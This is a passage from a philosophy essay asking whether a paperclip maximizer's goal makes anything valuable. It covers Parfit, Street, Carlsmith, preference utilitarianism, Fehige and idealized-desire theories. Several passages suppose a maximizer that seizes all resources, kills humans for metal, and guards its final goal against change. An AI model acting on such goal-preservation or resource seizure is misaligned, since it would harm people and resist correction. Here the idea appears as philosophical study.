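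Rawls's conclusion is only about the man's own good. He observes that things commonly recognized as good tend to benefit others too, and he thinks this is partly why we praise them. Counting grass benefits nobody else, so Rawls can call it good for this man without implying that anyone else should want more of it. He accepts something like premise 1 as a claim about welfare and does not need the bridge premise.

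The grass counter also enjoys counting. Someone who thinks pleasure is good for people can therefore agree with Rawls about this man and still deny that wanting something is enough to make it good for anyone. To test whether wanting is enough, we would have to imagine that he still wants to count but gets no pleasure from it, which would make him much more like the man with the radios.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that some desires are irrational in themselves, even if they involve no mistake about the facts. His example, which Bostrom later borrowed, is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. Once a Tuesday arrives, the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him, but beforehand he would choose a painful operation on that day over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he himself will be the one in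 pain, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. He can explain his preference only by saying that the agony will be on a Tuesday, which Parfit thinks is no reason to prefer it.

A subjectivist who counts only idealized desires might answer that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such desires. Parfit replies that if "thinking clearly" is defined to exclude them, the subjectivist has conceded that they are irrational. If she is instead predicting what clear thinkers would desire, she might be wrong, and a complete theory of rationality should criticize such desires whether or not anyone would have them.

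Parfit thinks it is irrational to care a great deal about suffering, but only up to an arbitrary line that makes no difference to the suffering. He compares the Tuesday man with someone who gives generously to victims of fires and floods within a mile of his home, and nothing to victims a mile and a quarter away. Having no concern for others would, in his view, be deplorable but perhaps not irrational.

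The maximizer doesn't draw a line of this kind, because it counts every paperclip, regardless of place or day. Parfit could call its goal irrational only by relying on his more general claim that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring. He applies this claim leniently. He takes from Thomas Nagel the example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon simply because he likes the idea, and calls this desire "an excellent whim", though he considers wanting parsley in the sea a poor one. The same leniency might extend to a devoted maximizer, which loves paperclips, but not to a bare one, which doesn't like the idea of paperclips or of anything else.

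Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula has an evil aim, not just an odd one. Like the Roman emperor, he wants above all to make other people suffer, but he is thoroughly consistent and makes no factual mistakes, so more reflection wouldn't change him. If reasons depend only on an agent's own attitudes, he has reason to torture people. If the bridge premise is also true, his victims' suffering is to some degree impartially good, and the victims themselves have some reason to want it.

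This is worse than anything the paperclip case implies. Someone might accept that a paperclip has a minute amount of value because a machine wants it, but hardly anyone will say the same of agony. The Caligula case therefore gives subjectivists about value in general a stronger motive for rejecting the bridge premise than the maximizer does. A subjectivist about reasons who rejects it can add that, although Caligula has reason to torture people, everybody else has excellent reason to stop him. Many people will still find it hard to accept that he has reason to torture anyone.

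### Street's defense of coherent eccentrics

In her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Sharon Street accepts that "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose aims are bizarre but who make no mistake by their own standards, have the reasons that their attitudes imply. She thinks we resist this because we fail to imagine such people fully and coherently. That could easily happen with Caligula. Human torturers usually also want affection or respect, and cruelty makes them lose both. A reader who feels that Caligula must be missing something may be picturing one of them, although the Caligula in the example wants neither affection nor respect.

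It is unclear what the Tuesday man is like on a Tuesday. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, explains that Street distinguishes two possibilities. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is content with the operation he has scheduled, but on Tuesday he regrets it and tries to get out of it. His earlier stages plot to make the Tuesday stage suffer so that later stages can avoid some lesser pain. Chappell remarks that it is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday. The Monday man's fault may then be that he imposes suffering on someone against that person's will, which would be immoral but not necessarily irrational.

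In the second version, the man's indifference lasts through Tuesday. Street calls him Indy. Perhaps because of some peculiar evolutionary history, he regularly becomes detached from pain, rather like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and these periods happen to fall on Tuesdays. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. Once we know this, it seems quite sensible for him to have his operations on Tuesdays.

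Chappell objects that Indy's indifference to pain isn't really about Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one day that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. He cares about how pain affects him, and the date is a coincidence. A proper test needs an agent whose psychology is the same all week and who discounts pain on Tuesdays because they are Tuesdays. If this agent wrongly believes it is Wednesday, pain is as agonizing for him as ever.

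Chappell then offers Indy a choice between two sessions in an experience machine. In the first, he suffers intensely on Tuesday, after being brainwashed to think it is Wednesday if he would otherwise detach himself. In the second, he suffers moderately on Wednesday. Someone truly indifferent to future Tuesdays picks the first, but if Indy does so, he no longer seems reasonable. If he picks the second, he was trying to avoid suffering all along, as most people do.

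This is a good objection to how Street defends her view. Indy became easier to sympathize with as the details accumulated, but only because they gave him a familiar motive. The objection is weaker against the view itself. Street can say that Chappell's agent also has the reasons his attitudes imply, and Chappell's reply is ultimately that the agent still seems irrational. But Street would find it much harder to blame that impression on careless imagining, because the agent is already coherent and described in detail.

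Chappell's agent also differs slightly from the man Parfit described, who cares in the normal way throughout every Tuesday. Parfit's man is closer to the first version, in which the change happens at midnight. He will spend the operation wishing he had chosen Wednesday, and some subjectivists could use this to criticize his choice without giving up subjectivism.

*Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2019) describes the dispute. Most subjectivists, including Street, have held that a person's reasons come only from his current desires, apart from reasons to take the means to what he wants. On this view, if a man doesn't care now about pain next Tuesday, that pain gives him no reason now to avoid it. David Sobel disagrees. Being in agony partly consists in disliking what one feels, and Sobel counts disliking as a kind of desire, so the man will have a reason on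 Tuesday to avoid the pain. Sobel adds, as a principle of rationality, that anyone who will have a reason to get something later has a reason now to make getting it easier. The man therefore has a reason now to choose to have the pain on Wednesday instead, whether or not he cares.

Shemmer, also a subjectivist, thinks Sobel has not justified the principle. Sobel defends it by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns, but the dispute is about whether future concerns should count now. That they will be the same person's concerns doesn't settle this. Shemmer points out that my birthday in ten years will also be mine, but I needn't celebrate it today. The principle is also demanding. A scholar who knew that he would one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money would have to start helping his future self get rich, even if such a life doesn't attract him now.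 Shemmer thinks that future reasons sometimes have authority in the present, and that how much they have varies from person to person.

None of this gives a subjectivist grounds for criticizing a paperclip maximizer. The Tuesday man is open to criticism because his later self will object to what he did. A maximizer expects to keep wanting paperclips and acts to make sure it does, so it is unlikely to regret its factories later.

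### How the maximizer differs from the human cases

Readers tend to attribute ordinary motives to people like these. Rawls himself wondered whether the grass counter was neurotic, and Indy turned out to be avoiding suffering. Even when a philosopher says that no other motive lies behind the aim, it is hard to believe that a man counting grass isn't a little bored or secretly enjoying it. The bare maximizer has no hidden motives. It isn't bored, it takes no pleasure in paperclips, and it has no neglected friendships that it will come to miss.

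This makes it harder to follow Street's advice to imagine eccentrics fully. Imagining Caligula fully means seeing the world as he sees it, which is unpleasant but possible. The world may not seem any way at all to a bare maximizer, and someone who tries to picture it from the inside will probably give it an inner life that the example excludes. Street could say that its goal provides reasons anyway, but then she can't expect imagining it more vividly to make this easier to believe.

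The human cases also can't show whether experience is necessary for valuing, because everyone in them is conscious. Smithies and Weiss describe the radio man as a partial "affective zombie", who feels nothing about radios but has feelings about other things. A bare maximizer feels nothing about anything, so a verdict about the radio man may not apply to it, or may apply for a different reason.

Some writers expect a capable machine to recognize on its own that an aim is pointless. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that evolution built humans to reproduce, but their general ability to reason let them work out that Future Tuesday Indifference is irrational, which is some reason to think an AI would work it out too. This argument assumes that Parfit is right and Street is wrong. If reasons depend on attitudes, there may be no fact about the worthlessness of paperclips for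 the machine to find. The two cases also differ because humans who reject Future Tuesday Indifference already care about pain on the other six days and only have to extend that concern to Tuesday, while a maximizer has no similar concern to extend.

The last difference is power. The grass counter needs only a lawn and some time, whereas the maximizer would take everything around it, including people. People who are frightened of the machine may be reluctant to grant that its goal makes anything valuable. But the danger gives everyone else a reason to stop it, as they have with Caligula, and has no bearing on whether its paperclips are worth anything. To set the fear aside, one can imagine a maximizer locked in a shed with a spool of wire, unable ever to get out. If it loved its work, Rawls's verdict on the grass counter would seem to fit it fairly well, but if it felt nothing, it would be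 closer to Quinn's man, who turns on radios that nobody wants to hear.

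## Benevolence, and how much a satisfied goal would count

Suppose someone walking past the shed could push another spool of wire under the door. The maximizer inside would use it to make a few thousand more paperclips, which is all it wants. The passerby has no use for paperclips, and nobody will ever open the shed. Does she have any reason to give the maximizer the wire?

If the bridge premise is true, whatever is good relative to the machine is also impartially good to some degree. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, a collection of philosophical papers, quote a passage by William James that amounts to an argument for the premise. James takes any demand, however slight, made by any creature, however weak, and asks, "Ought it not, for its own sole sake, to be satisfied?" He thinks the only way to prove otherwise would be to find another creature with a conflicting demand, because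 he holds that the only possible reason anything ought to exist is that someone desires it.

James puts the burden of proof on whoever would ignore a demand. But even if every reason comes from a desire, it doesn't follow that every desire gives everyone a reason. Similarly, even if all debt comes from borrowing, one person's loan doesn't put the whole town in debt. A subjectivist about reasons can agree with James that nothing matters unless someone desires it, and still think the maximizer's desire gives a reason only to the maximizer.

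The woman outside the shed might still have a reason of her own to push the wire under the door. A subjectivist will say that she does if she cares about other agents getting what they want, whatever it is. Someone this benevolent would act as if the bridge premise were true, without believing that everyone else has to. It is less clear that a benevolent person would want to care about others in this way once she realized that it meant helping paperclip maximizers too.

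### What to give a paperclip maximizer

*In search of benevolence* (Carlsmith, 2021) asks in its subtitle what you should get Clippy, a paperclip maximizer, for Christmas. Carlsmith begins with a common picture of altruism, in which an egoist promotes only his own self-interest and an altruist promotes other people's as well. An impartial altruist gives everyone's self-interest the same weight, so she would be just as content with Bob's welfare at 10 and Sally's at 20 as with the reverse.

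Subjectivism starts from what agents prefer, and people have preferences about much more than their own welfare. Caroline, for example, wanted to help flood victims. An altruist who wants to promote someone's self-interest therefore needs to know more than what that person prefers.

Carlsmith illustrates this by asking readers to imagine being Clippy. Clippy sees what Joe would pay for, fight for and trade for, which is all it needs to know to deal with him. Nothing in that list marks some of Joe's preferences as his self-interest. Clippy would also have trouble applying the idea of self-interest to itself, because it is "just clipping", and doesn't do it for its own sake or anyone else's. If there are no mind-independent facts about what is good for someone, a subjectivist who wants to be altruistic has to decide for herself what to treat as good for others.

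She could treat a person's good as whatever he would want overall if he were informed and thinking clearly. Or she could choose something narrower, such as pleasure, a list of goods like friendship and knowledge, or the satisfaction of only those desires that concern his own life.

An altruist who promotes something narrower than what people want will sometimes help them in ways they would rather she didn't. Carlsmith imagines that an altruist can either send him on a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia, which he won't live to see. He wants the utopia, and would be very annoyed to get the cruise for his own good. In another example, Sally wants pleasure for Sally, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. An altruist who thinks welfare is pleasure gives them five units each when she could have given Sally nine. Only the altruist prefers this outcome,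 while Sally and Bob are both angry and wouldn't change their minds on further reflection.

An objectivist could answer that pleasure is good for Bob, whatever he thinks. A subjectivist can't give that answer, so Carlsmith compares her to Johnny Appleseed, who planted apple trees in many parts of America. He gave apple trees because he liked giving them, though some farmers might have preferred cherry trees.

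This matters much less among humans than with a maximizer. Most people like pleasure and friendship, so they are usually glad of what the altruist gives them even if they wanted something else more. A bare maximizer feels no pleasure, has no interest in friends and wants to survive only so that it can make paperclips. Even a devoted maximizer would consider a pleasant afternoon a waste of time if it made no paperclips. If the altruist wants to help either machine on its own terms, she has to give it paperclips.

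### Satisfying everyone's preferences

She can avoid imposing her own idea of welfare by becoming a preference utilitarian and doing whatever satisfies the most preferences across all agents. Most versions of the view count idealized preferences.

Carlsmith sees the attraction of counting a satisfied goal as valuable, though he ends up rejecting the view. He imagines a man who desperately wants someone to add a tennis ball to a distant box that the man will never see. Carlsmith would happily add the ball, and not only because it takes little effort. He can try to see the world as the man does, and he suspects that some things he himself likes would look silly to aliens. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, has strong intuitions in favor of both happiness and preferences, but ends up leaning toward idealized preferences.

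Some of the puzzles about it don't trouble him much. If a man prefers that his life go badly, and a person's life goes badly when their preferences are unsatisfied, then satisfying his preference seems to frustrate it. This resembles the paradox of "This sentence is false", and it arises for anyone who lets preferences refer to themselves.

A more serious problem is deciding which systems have preferences. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) points out that if we judge by behavior alone, every physical system has preferences, and any system in equilibrium already has what it wants. Evolution behaves enough like an agent that one might say it wants more copies of DNA, but nobody thinks we should devote a large part of our resources to storing DNA for it. Requiring some ability to plan would exclude evolution and the thermostat, but not the bare maximizer.

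#### Agents who might never exist

Suppose you are deciding whether to create Clippy. Clippy's goal is for paperclips to exist, and it doesn't care who makes them. If you could make more paperclips from the same materials than Clippy ever would, it would prefer that you do so and never create it. This is true even though creating Clippy seems generous, since it could then spend its life making paperclips.

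Once you serve the preferences of agents who will never exist, it is hard to know where to stop. As Carlsmith observes, there are infinitely many possible agents, with every possible goal, and infinitely many of them don't mind not existing as long as they get what they want. For every possible agent that wants more paperclips, another wants fewer. Their preferences might cancel out, or they might add up to something bizarre.

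The best reply is to count an agent's preferences only in outcomes in which it exists at some time. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (van Weelden 2019) draws a distinction that helps to justify this. On the object view, what is good for a person is the thing they desire. On the combo view, it is the combination of their desiring that thing and its being the case. If the combo view is right, paperclips that nobody ever wants satisfy nobody, so there is no need to make any for a machine that never exists.

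This reply has the odd consequence that Clippy, once it existed, could complain that you should have used its metal for paperclips. But human children could make a similar complaint. A couple might have a daughter who grows up to believe that they should have given their money to save whales instead of having children. Her parents can take her views seriously without concluding that they made a mistake.

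If a maximizer's goal creates value on the combo view, the value belongs to a state of affairs in which something wants paperclips and they exist. The paperclips are worth nothing on their own. A critic of subjectivism therefore can't conclude from this view that paperclips become valuable because a machine wants them, though the critic may find the view's actual implication almost as hard to accept.

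One could go further and count only the preferences that exist now. niplav objects that agents with stable preferences generally want to keep them, so we would have to help them do so, which leaves little room for anyone to grow morally. Some existing agent might also have a preference for as many copies of that same preference as possible, and if every new copy counts, we would have to fill the universe with them. We could prevent this by counting only the preferences that exist on a fixed date. niplav doesn't expect much practical trouble from human preferences, which are rarely consistent, but a paperclip maximizer would be as consistent and as determined to keep its goal as any agent could be.

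#### Distant maximizers

Carlsmith's main objection is simpler. In his thought experiment, you could save human lives, prevent animal suffering and help build a flourishing civilization, but you learn that distant star systems contain so many paperclip maximizers that building paperclip factories instead would satisfy more preferences overall. The maximizers will never meet anyone from Earth or find out what you did. Carlsmith isn't willing to build the factories.

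He also imagines a machine that produces one AI after another, each of which wants the universe arranged according to a different random ranking. A preference utilitarian works hard to satisfy them all in a remote region that none of them will ever see. Eventually the utilitarian would ask himself why he was doing this when he could be building a utopia.

A preference utilitarian can reply that on any view that adds up benefits, enough small benefits will sometimes outweigh a great loss. Someone who adds up pleasure must be willing to give up every concert hall on Earth if this would please enough mice. So perhaps the adding bothers us rather than the paperclips. This seems partly right, but the cases differ because each mouse would feel better, while the maximizers would never notice any change.

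However, Carlsmith can't rely on this difference, because he also wants altruists to promote a utopia they will never see. The preference utilitarian can ask why that unseen utopia should count when the maximizers' unseen paperclips don't. Carlsmith could answer that he cares about utopias and not about paperclips. That is a good answer for a subjectivist, but the maximizers have no reason to accept it.

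#### Distant sadists

Suppose that the distant agents are sadists who want someone to suffer in a particular patch of desert. A preference utilitarian will naturally say that the victim's preference not to suffer is stronger, but enough sadists, or sadists with strong enough preferences, would outweigh the victim. Carlsmith thinks it would be arbitrary to exclude sadistic preferences, because preference utilitarianism was attractive as a way to avoid imposing our own will. He adds that the case has the same structure as one in which many maximizers want the desert turned into paperclips and one conservationist wants it left as sand.

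The most promising reply is to count only preferences about an agent's own life. The distant desert isn't part of the sadists' lives, so their wishes about it don't count. Greaves and Lederman (2016) treat this restriction as a standard refinement in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. It is motivated by ordinary charity like Caroline's, not by cases involving sadists or machines.

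The same restriction excludes the distant maximizers' goals, since paperclips are not part of their lives. But it also excludes Carlsmith's wish for a utopia and Caroline's wish to help flood victims, so the altruist would again send people on cruises when they wanted something more important.

Tomasik suggests another possible reply when he discusses preferences against suffering that seem infinitely strong. If the victim has such a preference, no number of sadists with ordinary preferences can outweigh it. But a paperclip maximizer would give up anything else for one more paperclip, so its preference might look infinitely strong too. The preference utilitarian would have to explain why the victim's preference counts for more than the machine's, which is hard to do without mentioning how suffering feels.

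Carlsmith concludes that altruists should accept that they are like Johnny Appleseed. They have some idea of what makes a life good, and can offer it to those who want it without forcing it on others. He would still make some paperclips for a conscious Clippy that lay awake hoping for them, and he thinks cooperation and trade can provide further reasons to do what other agents want. But he doesn't think a preference has a claim on him just because some agent has it. If he is right, a person can be thoroughly benevolent without acting as if the bridge premise were true.

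### If every satisfied goal counts

Even if we accept the bridge premise, it doesn't tell us how much value a maximizer's success would have. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) argues that desire-based theories of welfare need a principle for combining desires. Agreeing that it is better for a desire to be satisfied than frustrated doesn't settle whether it is good to create a new desire and satisfy it.

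This illustration uses invented numbers to compare three populations. The first is ten billion humans who get everything they want. The second is a single maximizer that controls a galaxy and makes 10⁴⁰ paperclips, the most it can make. The third is ten trillion maximizers that share the same galaxy and the same 10⁴⁰ paperclips.

One unit is the satisfaction of a human who gets everything she wants. Without a cap, we add up all the satisfaction, and for illustration we assume that each paperclip gives each maximizer a trillionth of a unit. With a cap, no agent can contribute more than one unit, however much it gets. The third method comes from Fehige (1998), who argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that creating a preference and satisfying it is no better than never creating it. The table assumes that all the agents are new and fully satisfied.

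| Population | No cap | Cap of one unit per agent | Fehige's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion humans | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 0 |
| One maximizer | 10²⁸ | At most 1 | 0 |
| Ten trillion maximizers | 10⁴¹ | At most 10¹³ | 0 |

Without a cap, the lone maximizer outscores humanity by a factor of 10¹⁸. It could raise the total further just by copying itself. Ten trillion maximizers would score higher than one with no more paperclips, because each wants all the paperclips to exist, so every paperclip satisfies all ten trillion.

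These results depend heavily on how much a paperclip counts. If each paperclip gave the maximizer 10⁻³⁰ of a unit, the lone maximizer would count for as much as the ten billion humans. At 10⁻³⁵, it would count for as much as a hundred thousand people. We can't determine which of these numbers is right from facts about the maximizer.

With the cap, the lone maximizer contributes at most as much as one satisfied human, whether it fills one galaxy or a million with paperclips. If it killed ten billion humans to get the metal, the world would lose ten billion units and gain at most one. Critics who think paperclips are worth nothing will still object to counting that one. But a subjectivist who accepts both the bridge premise and the cap has no reason to welcome a lone maximizer as humanity's successor.

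Even with a cap on how much each agent counts, ten trillion maximizers could contribute a thousand times as much as ten billion humans. We therefore need to know how many agents there are, which is not always obvious with software. Ten trillion copies of one program, all running in the same way and wanting the same thing, might be ten trillion agents or a single agent in many places. Counting each distinct goal once, however many agents have it, would avoid this question, but a million people's wish for peace would then count no more than one person's.

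#### A satisfied preference and no preference at all

Fehige calls his view antifrustrationism. In one of his examples, we paint a tree beside the Sydney Opera House red, then slip Kate a pill that makes her want the tree to be red. Her wish comes true, but it is hard to believe that we have done her a favor. Parfit described a similar case, in which someone receives an addictive drug, wakes every morning with a strong desire for more and can satisfy it at once. Peter Singer compares such a view to keeping a ledger in which each new preference is a debt and satisfying it only cancels the debt.

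In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, Fehige writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." A new civilization of fully satisfied maximizers would therefore add no value. Creating maximizers could easily do harm, because one that always wants more paperclips than there are can never be fully satisfied. The humans they displaced would also have wanted to go on living, and on this view no number of satisfied maximizers could make up for frustrating that desire.

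The same reasoning applies to human happiness. A new civilization of people who have everything they want would be no better than an empty planet, and it would be worse if one of them had a single unsatisfied wish. Carlsmith complains that views of this kind prefer nothingness to a utopia with one papercut. Heathwood points out that we seem to benefit a friend when we introduce her to a hobby or a dish that she comes to love, even though she didn't want it before. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists eight published critiques of the view. A subjectivist who adopts it only to avoid valuing a paperclip maximizer's satisfied goals would give up a great deal.

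Fehige's view removes the argument for creating more maximizers or distant sadists, but it doesn't help with those that already exist. The maximizer in the shed already wants paperclips, so if the bridge premise is true, the woman outside has some reason to push the wire under the door. If distant sadists already exist, their frustration counts too.

### Comparing the strength of preferences

The illustration assumed that a paperclip gives a maximizer a trillionth of a unit because there is no agreed way to find the actual number. It is easier to measure the relative strength of two preferences when both belong to the same agent. Suppose a woman scores her worst job offer 0 and her best 1. If she is indifferent between a third job for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best job and a 30% chance of the worst, the third job scores 0.7. A maximizer whose satisfaction is proportional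 to the number of paperclips would be indifferent between 500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or none.

This method, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, leaves open the zero point and the size of the unit, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a function *u* represents an agent's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number. Multiplying all the maximizer's scores by a billion therefore doesn't change what it prefers or does, but it makes the maximizer count a billion times as much when we add its scores to a human's.

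Greaves and Lederman explain why this is a problem for anyone who bases welfare on preferences. Emily and Faruk each have their own ranking of possible states of affairs, and nothing obvious connects the two. But some comparisons between people are surely true. A mosquito net benefits a child in a malarial region much more than losing five dollars harms the donor who paid for it. Greaves and Lederman think that sensible public policy depends on such facts, and that a theory that can't allow for them is implausible.

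The economist John Harsanyi proposed basing these comparisons on "extended preferences", which are preferences about being different people. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena might also prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. This puts both situations on a single scale.

Adler develops this approach in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, but acknowledges that welfare economics has never resolved how to compare people and that empathy fails when we can't take on another person's attributes. Imagining having Laurence's tastes is hard enough, and there may be nothing to imagine about being a bare maximizer. Asking the machine for its own extended preferences wouldn't help either. It would rather be a happy human than a maximizer if that led to more paperclips, so its preference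 wouldn't be evidence of how well the human's life is going.

Harsanyi also thought that everyone has the same extended preferences at bottom, which would give us a single scale for everybody. Greaves and Lederman deny that this holds for people who are merely informed and rational in the ordinary sense, and the claim would be even less plausible if we included maximizers. They argue that the approach must contradict what people prefer for their own lives, leave many cases impossible to compare, or rely on an unattractive account of how preferences determine what is better. In the collection Fehige and Wessels edited, John Broome argues that extended preferences can't provide comparisons between people if we start only with the order in which each person ranks things.

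Greaves and Lederman briefly discuss deriving comparisons from the structure of each agent's ranking. A simple version gives every agent 0 for its worst possible outcome and 1 for its best, much as the cap in the illustration does. This treats agents equally in one sense, but someone who cares passionately about how things turn out counts no more than someone who hardly cares. The scores also depend on what we take to be possible. A maximizer that has filled its galaxy with paperclips scores 1 if that galaxy is all it could reach, but only a half if it could also have filled another of the same size.

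Someone who thinks that welfare consists of pleasure has more evidence for comparing it between individuals, because she can look for similarities between their brains. A bare maximizer has no pleasure to compare, and although a devoted maximizer does, by measuring it we would learn how the machine feels, not how strongly it prefers paperclips. It might feel only mild pleasure at each new paperclip and still sacrifice everything else for one.

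A preference utilitarian choosing whether to supply a hospital or a paperclip factory would therefore need to decide for herself how much a paperclip counts. The patients and the maximizers would want her to give paperclips very different weights, and whichever weight she chose, she would impose her will on one of them.

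## Requiring informed and reflective endorsement

A subjectivist doesn't have to decide how much a paperclip counts if the maximizer's goal doesn't count at all. Some restrictive replies are meant to exclude that goal by requiring that goals be informed, and others by requiring that agents endorse them. Philosophers proposed both conditions for reasons unrelated to machines.

### Two conditions on goals

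People often want things because they are mistaken about them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants wouldn't be good for her. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting what would be good for them, as when a man who has never tasted pineapple doesn't want it but would love it.

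Because of such cases, many subjectivists count only idealized desires. Under their informed-desire condition, an agent's desire for something confers value only if the agent would still want that thing for its own sake after learning the relevant facts, correcting errors in its reasoning and resolving conflicts among its desires. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. Peter Railton and Michael Smith imagine an improved version of the agent who advises the actual one. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, explains that Smith looks to what a fully rational version of someone would want the real person to do. A fully rational version of an alcoholic might be able to enjoy one glass of wine, but would want the real alcoholic to have none.

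Under the endorsement condition, a goal confers value only if the agent approves of it on reflection. Harry Frankfurt made this idea famous with his account of higher-order desires, such as a reluctant addict's wish that he didn't want his drug. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who acts on whatever desire is strongest without caring which one it is.

It is safer to treat endorsement as a favorable attitude toward having the goal than as a belief that the goal is worthwhile. If endorsement were such a belief, the subjectivist would be saying that things are valuable because someone believes they are. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, finds this much less tempting than the view that chocolate ice cream is better for someone because she likes it.

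A desire can meet either condition without meeting the other. A woman may be proud of wanting to support a charity whose director, unknown to her, pockets the donations. A man may understand his rivalry with his brother perfectly and still want his brother to fail, while wishing he did not have that desire.

### How the four maximizers do

A paperclip maximizer easily meets the informed-desire condition. An office manager who wants paperclips would lose interest if she learned that her office was going paperless, but the maximizer wants them for their own sake, so learning this wouldn't change its desire. Even if it learned all of chemistry, history and moral philosophy, it would still want paperclips and would use whatever was relevant to make more of them. Its desires can't conflict either, because it has only one final goal.

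Humans have more trouble meeting this condition than the maximizer, which would end up wanting paperclips regardless of the order in which it read things. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith discusses "idealizing subjectivism", on which what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. One of his worries is that it may be indeterminate what that version would value. Someone who reads the great moralists first and the great novelists second might end up with different values than if she had read them in the other order, and it is hard to say which version of her is the ideal one.

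A defender of the condition can require more than knowledge of the facts. Henry Sidgwick, whom Sobel quotes, wanted the desirer to have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting the desired thing would be like. The bare and reflective maximizers have no experiences, so they can't know what friendship is like, and their preference for paperclips over friendship may therefore be uninformed.

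But to give these machines the missing knowledge, we would have to give them feelings, and we might learn very little from the new creature's preferences about what the old machine cared about. Humans face a milder form of this problem. Sobel points out that someone who has had many kisses can no longer learn what a different first kiss would have been like. If a perfect forecast of every option is too much to ask of people, it seems unfair to disqualify a machine for lacking one.

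The devoted maximizer avoids the difficulty, since we can suppose that it has felt friendship, grief and delight in music, and still prefers paperclips. Sobel similarly imagines that Rawls's grass counter knows vividly what a life of friends and more meaningful activity would be like, chooses grass anyway and never regrets it. With these details added, Sobel finds it less clear that the man should go back to the cocktail party. If we agree with Sobel about the grass counter, it would be hard to call the devoted maximizer's goal uninformed.

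The endorsement condition excludes the bare maximizer, which never examines its goal. But it excludes too much, because a dog that wants to get out of a hot car doesn't examine its goals either. A subjectivist could answer that the dog would approve of its desire if it were able to reflect. However, the bare maximizer would also approve of its goal if it reflected, so hypothetical endorsement doesn't exclude it.

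The reflective maximizer passes easily, because it has only its own goal to judge by. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping a final goal can matter more than surviving. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to avoid deletion, as long as a copy with the same goal carries on. He allows that an agent might want to change if it had a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate, but the maximizer has no such goal.

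A more awkward exception, also from Bostrom, is that other agents' preferences about what a machine wants can give it a reason to change its goals. Suppose a rich stamp collector offers to build a million paperclip factories if the maximizer lets her reprogram it to want stamps. If it trusts her and couldn't make as many paperclips by refusing, it will accept. It apparently approved of wanting paperclips only because wanting them was a good way to get them.

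The machine's willingness to give up its desire for paperclips need not mean that it never really endorsed its goal. Suppose a mother could save her son's life only by taking a drug that would end her love for him. She might well take it, and nobody would infer that she had never valued him. She would probably be sorry to lose her love, while the machine would not be sorry to lose its desire, but being willing to give up a desire for the sake of its object still seems to be a sign of commitment to the object. Critics of subjectivism can also give the machine a second final goal of being the kind of machine that wants paperclips. It would then turn down some of the stamp collector's smaller offers, but its paperclips would seem no more valuable.

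Perhaps the test is too easy for an agent with a single goal. When a man asks whether his ambition is worth having, his love for his family can count against it, so it means something if the ambition survives. The maximizer has nothing that could count against paperclips. A subjectivist could therefore require a form of reflection that the goal might have failed. But suppose the machine also wants staples. It can now ask whether making paperclips takes too much wire away from staples, and after careful thought it settles on three paperclips for every staple. Its goals have survived a real test, but few people will think this makes them worth anything. Human reflection also has to stop somewhere, usually at values that people don't check against anything deeper.

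The unfeeling maximizer and the devoted one will both pass this test if they reflect on their goal and fail if they don't. Strangely, a devoted maximizer that grieves over rusty paperclips fails if it has never asked itself whether it should grieve, while a reflective maximizer with no inner life passes. People who feel some sympathy for the first machine and none for the second must be responding to something other than endorsement.

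### Would fully rational agents agree?

These results assume that a maximizer could be fully rational and still want paperclips. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a reason to doubt this. As Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith claims that statements about what agents have reason to do can be true only if the desires of all fully rational creatures would converge, and that we can be fairly confident they would. If Smith is right about both, a maximizer that became fully rational would come to share at least some of the desires that fully rational humans would have.

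Smith expects convergence partly because of how he thinks people should deliberate. According to Hills, he requires them to make their desires systematically justifiable. For example, a woman might want to help her sister, her neighbor and a man who has fallen in the street. These desires make more sense together if she also wants to help people in general, which may lead her to help someone she would otherwise have ignored. Hills denies that rational deliberation has to include this step.

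Even if reflection does lead an agent to generalize its desires, the maximizer has already done this, since its desires for particular paperclips all follow from one general desire. Someone could ask why it wants paperclips but not staples, which are also pieces of bent wire. A desire for wire fasteners of every kind would be more general, and a desire for metal objects more general still. But generalizing a desire does not in itself lead toward human happiness. An agent that kept generalizing might eventually want as much as possible of everything, including misery.

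As *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* reports, Smith also argues that moral debate has tended to end in agreement, and that this is good inductive evidence that it will continue to do so. But everyone in those debates was human, with similar emotions and needs, and they had to live with one another. If they came to agree because of what they had in common, their agreement is poor evidence about a machine that has none of it.

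Smith also needs complete agreement. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this makes his position vulnerable to an example from Gilbert Harman, in which a successful criminal sees no reason to stop robbing people. One fully rational criminal would prevent unanimity, and so would one fully rational maximizer. If such a maximizer is even possible, Smith's first claim implies that no statement about what anyone has reason to do is true. He therefore has to say that a maximizer can't be fully rational, however clever it is.

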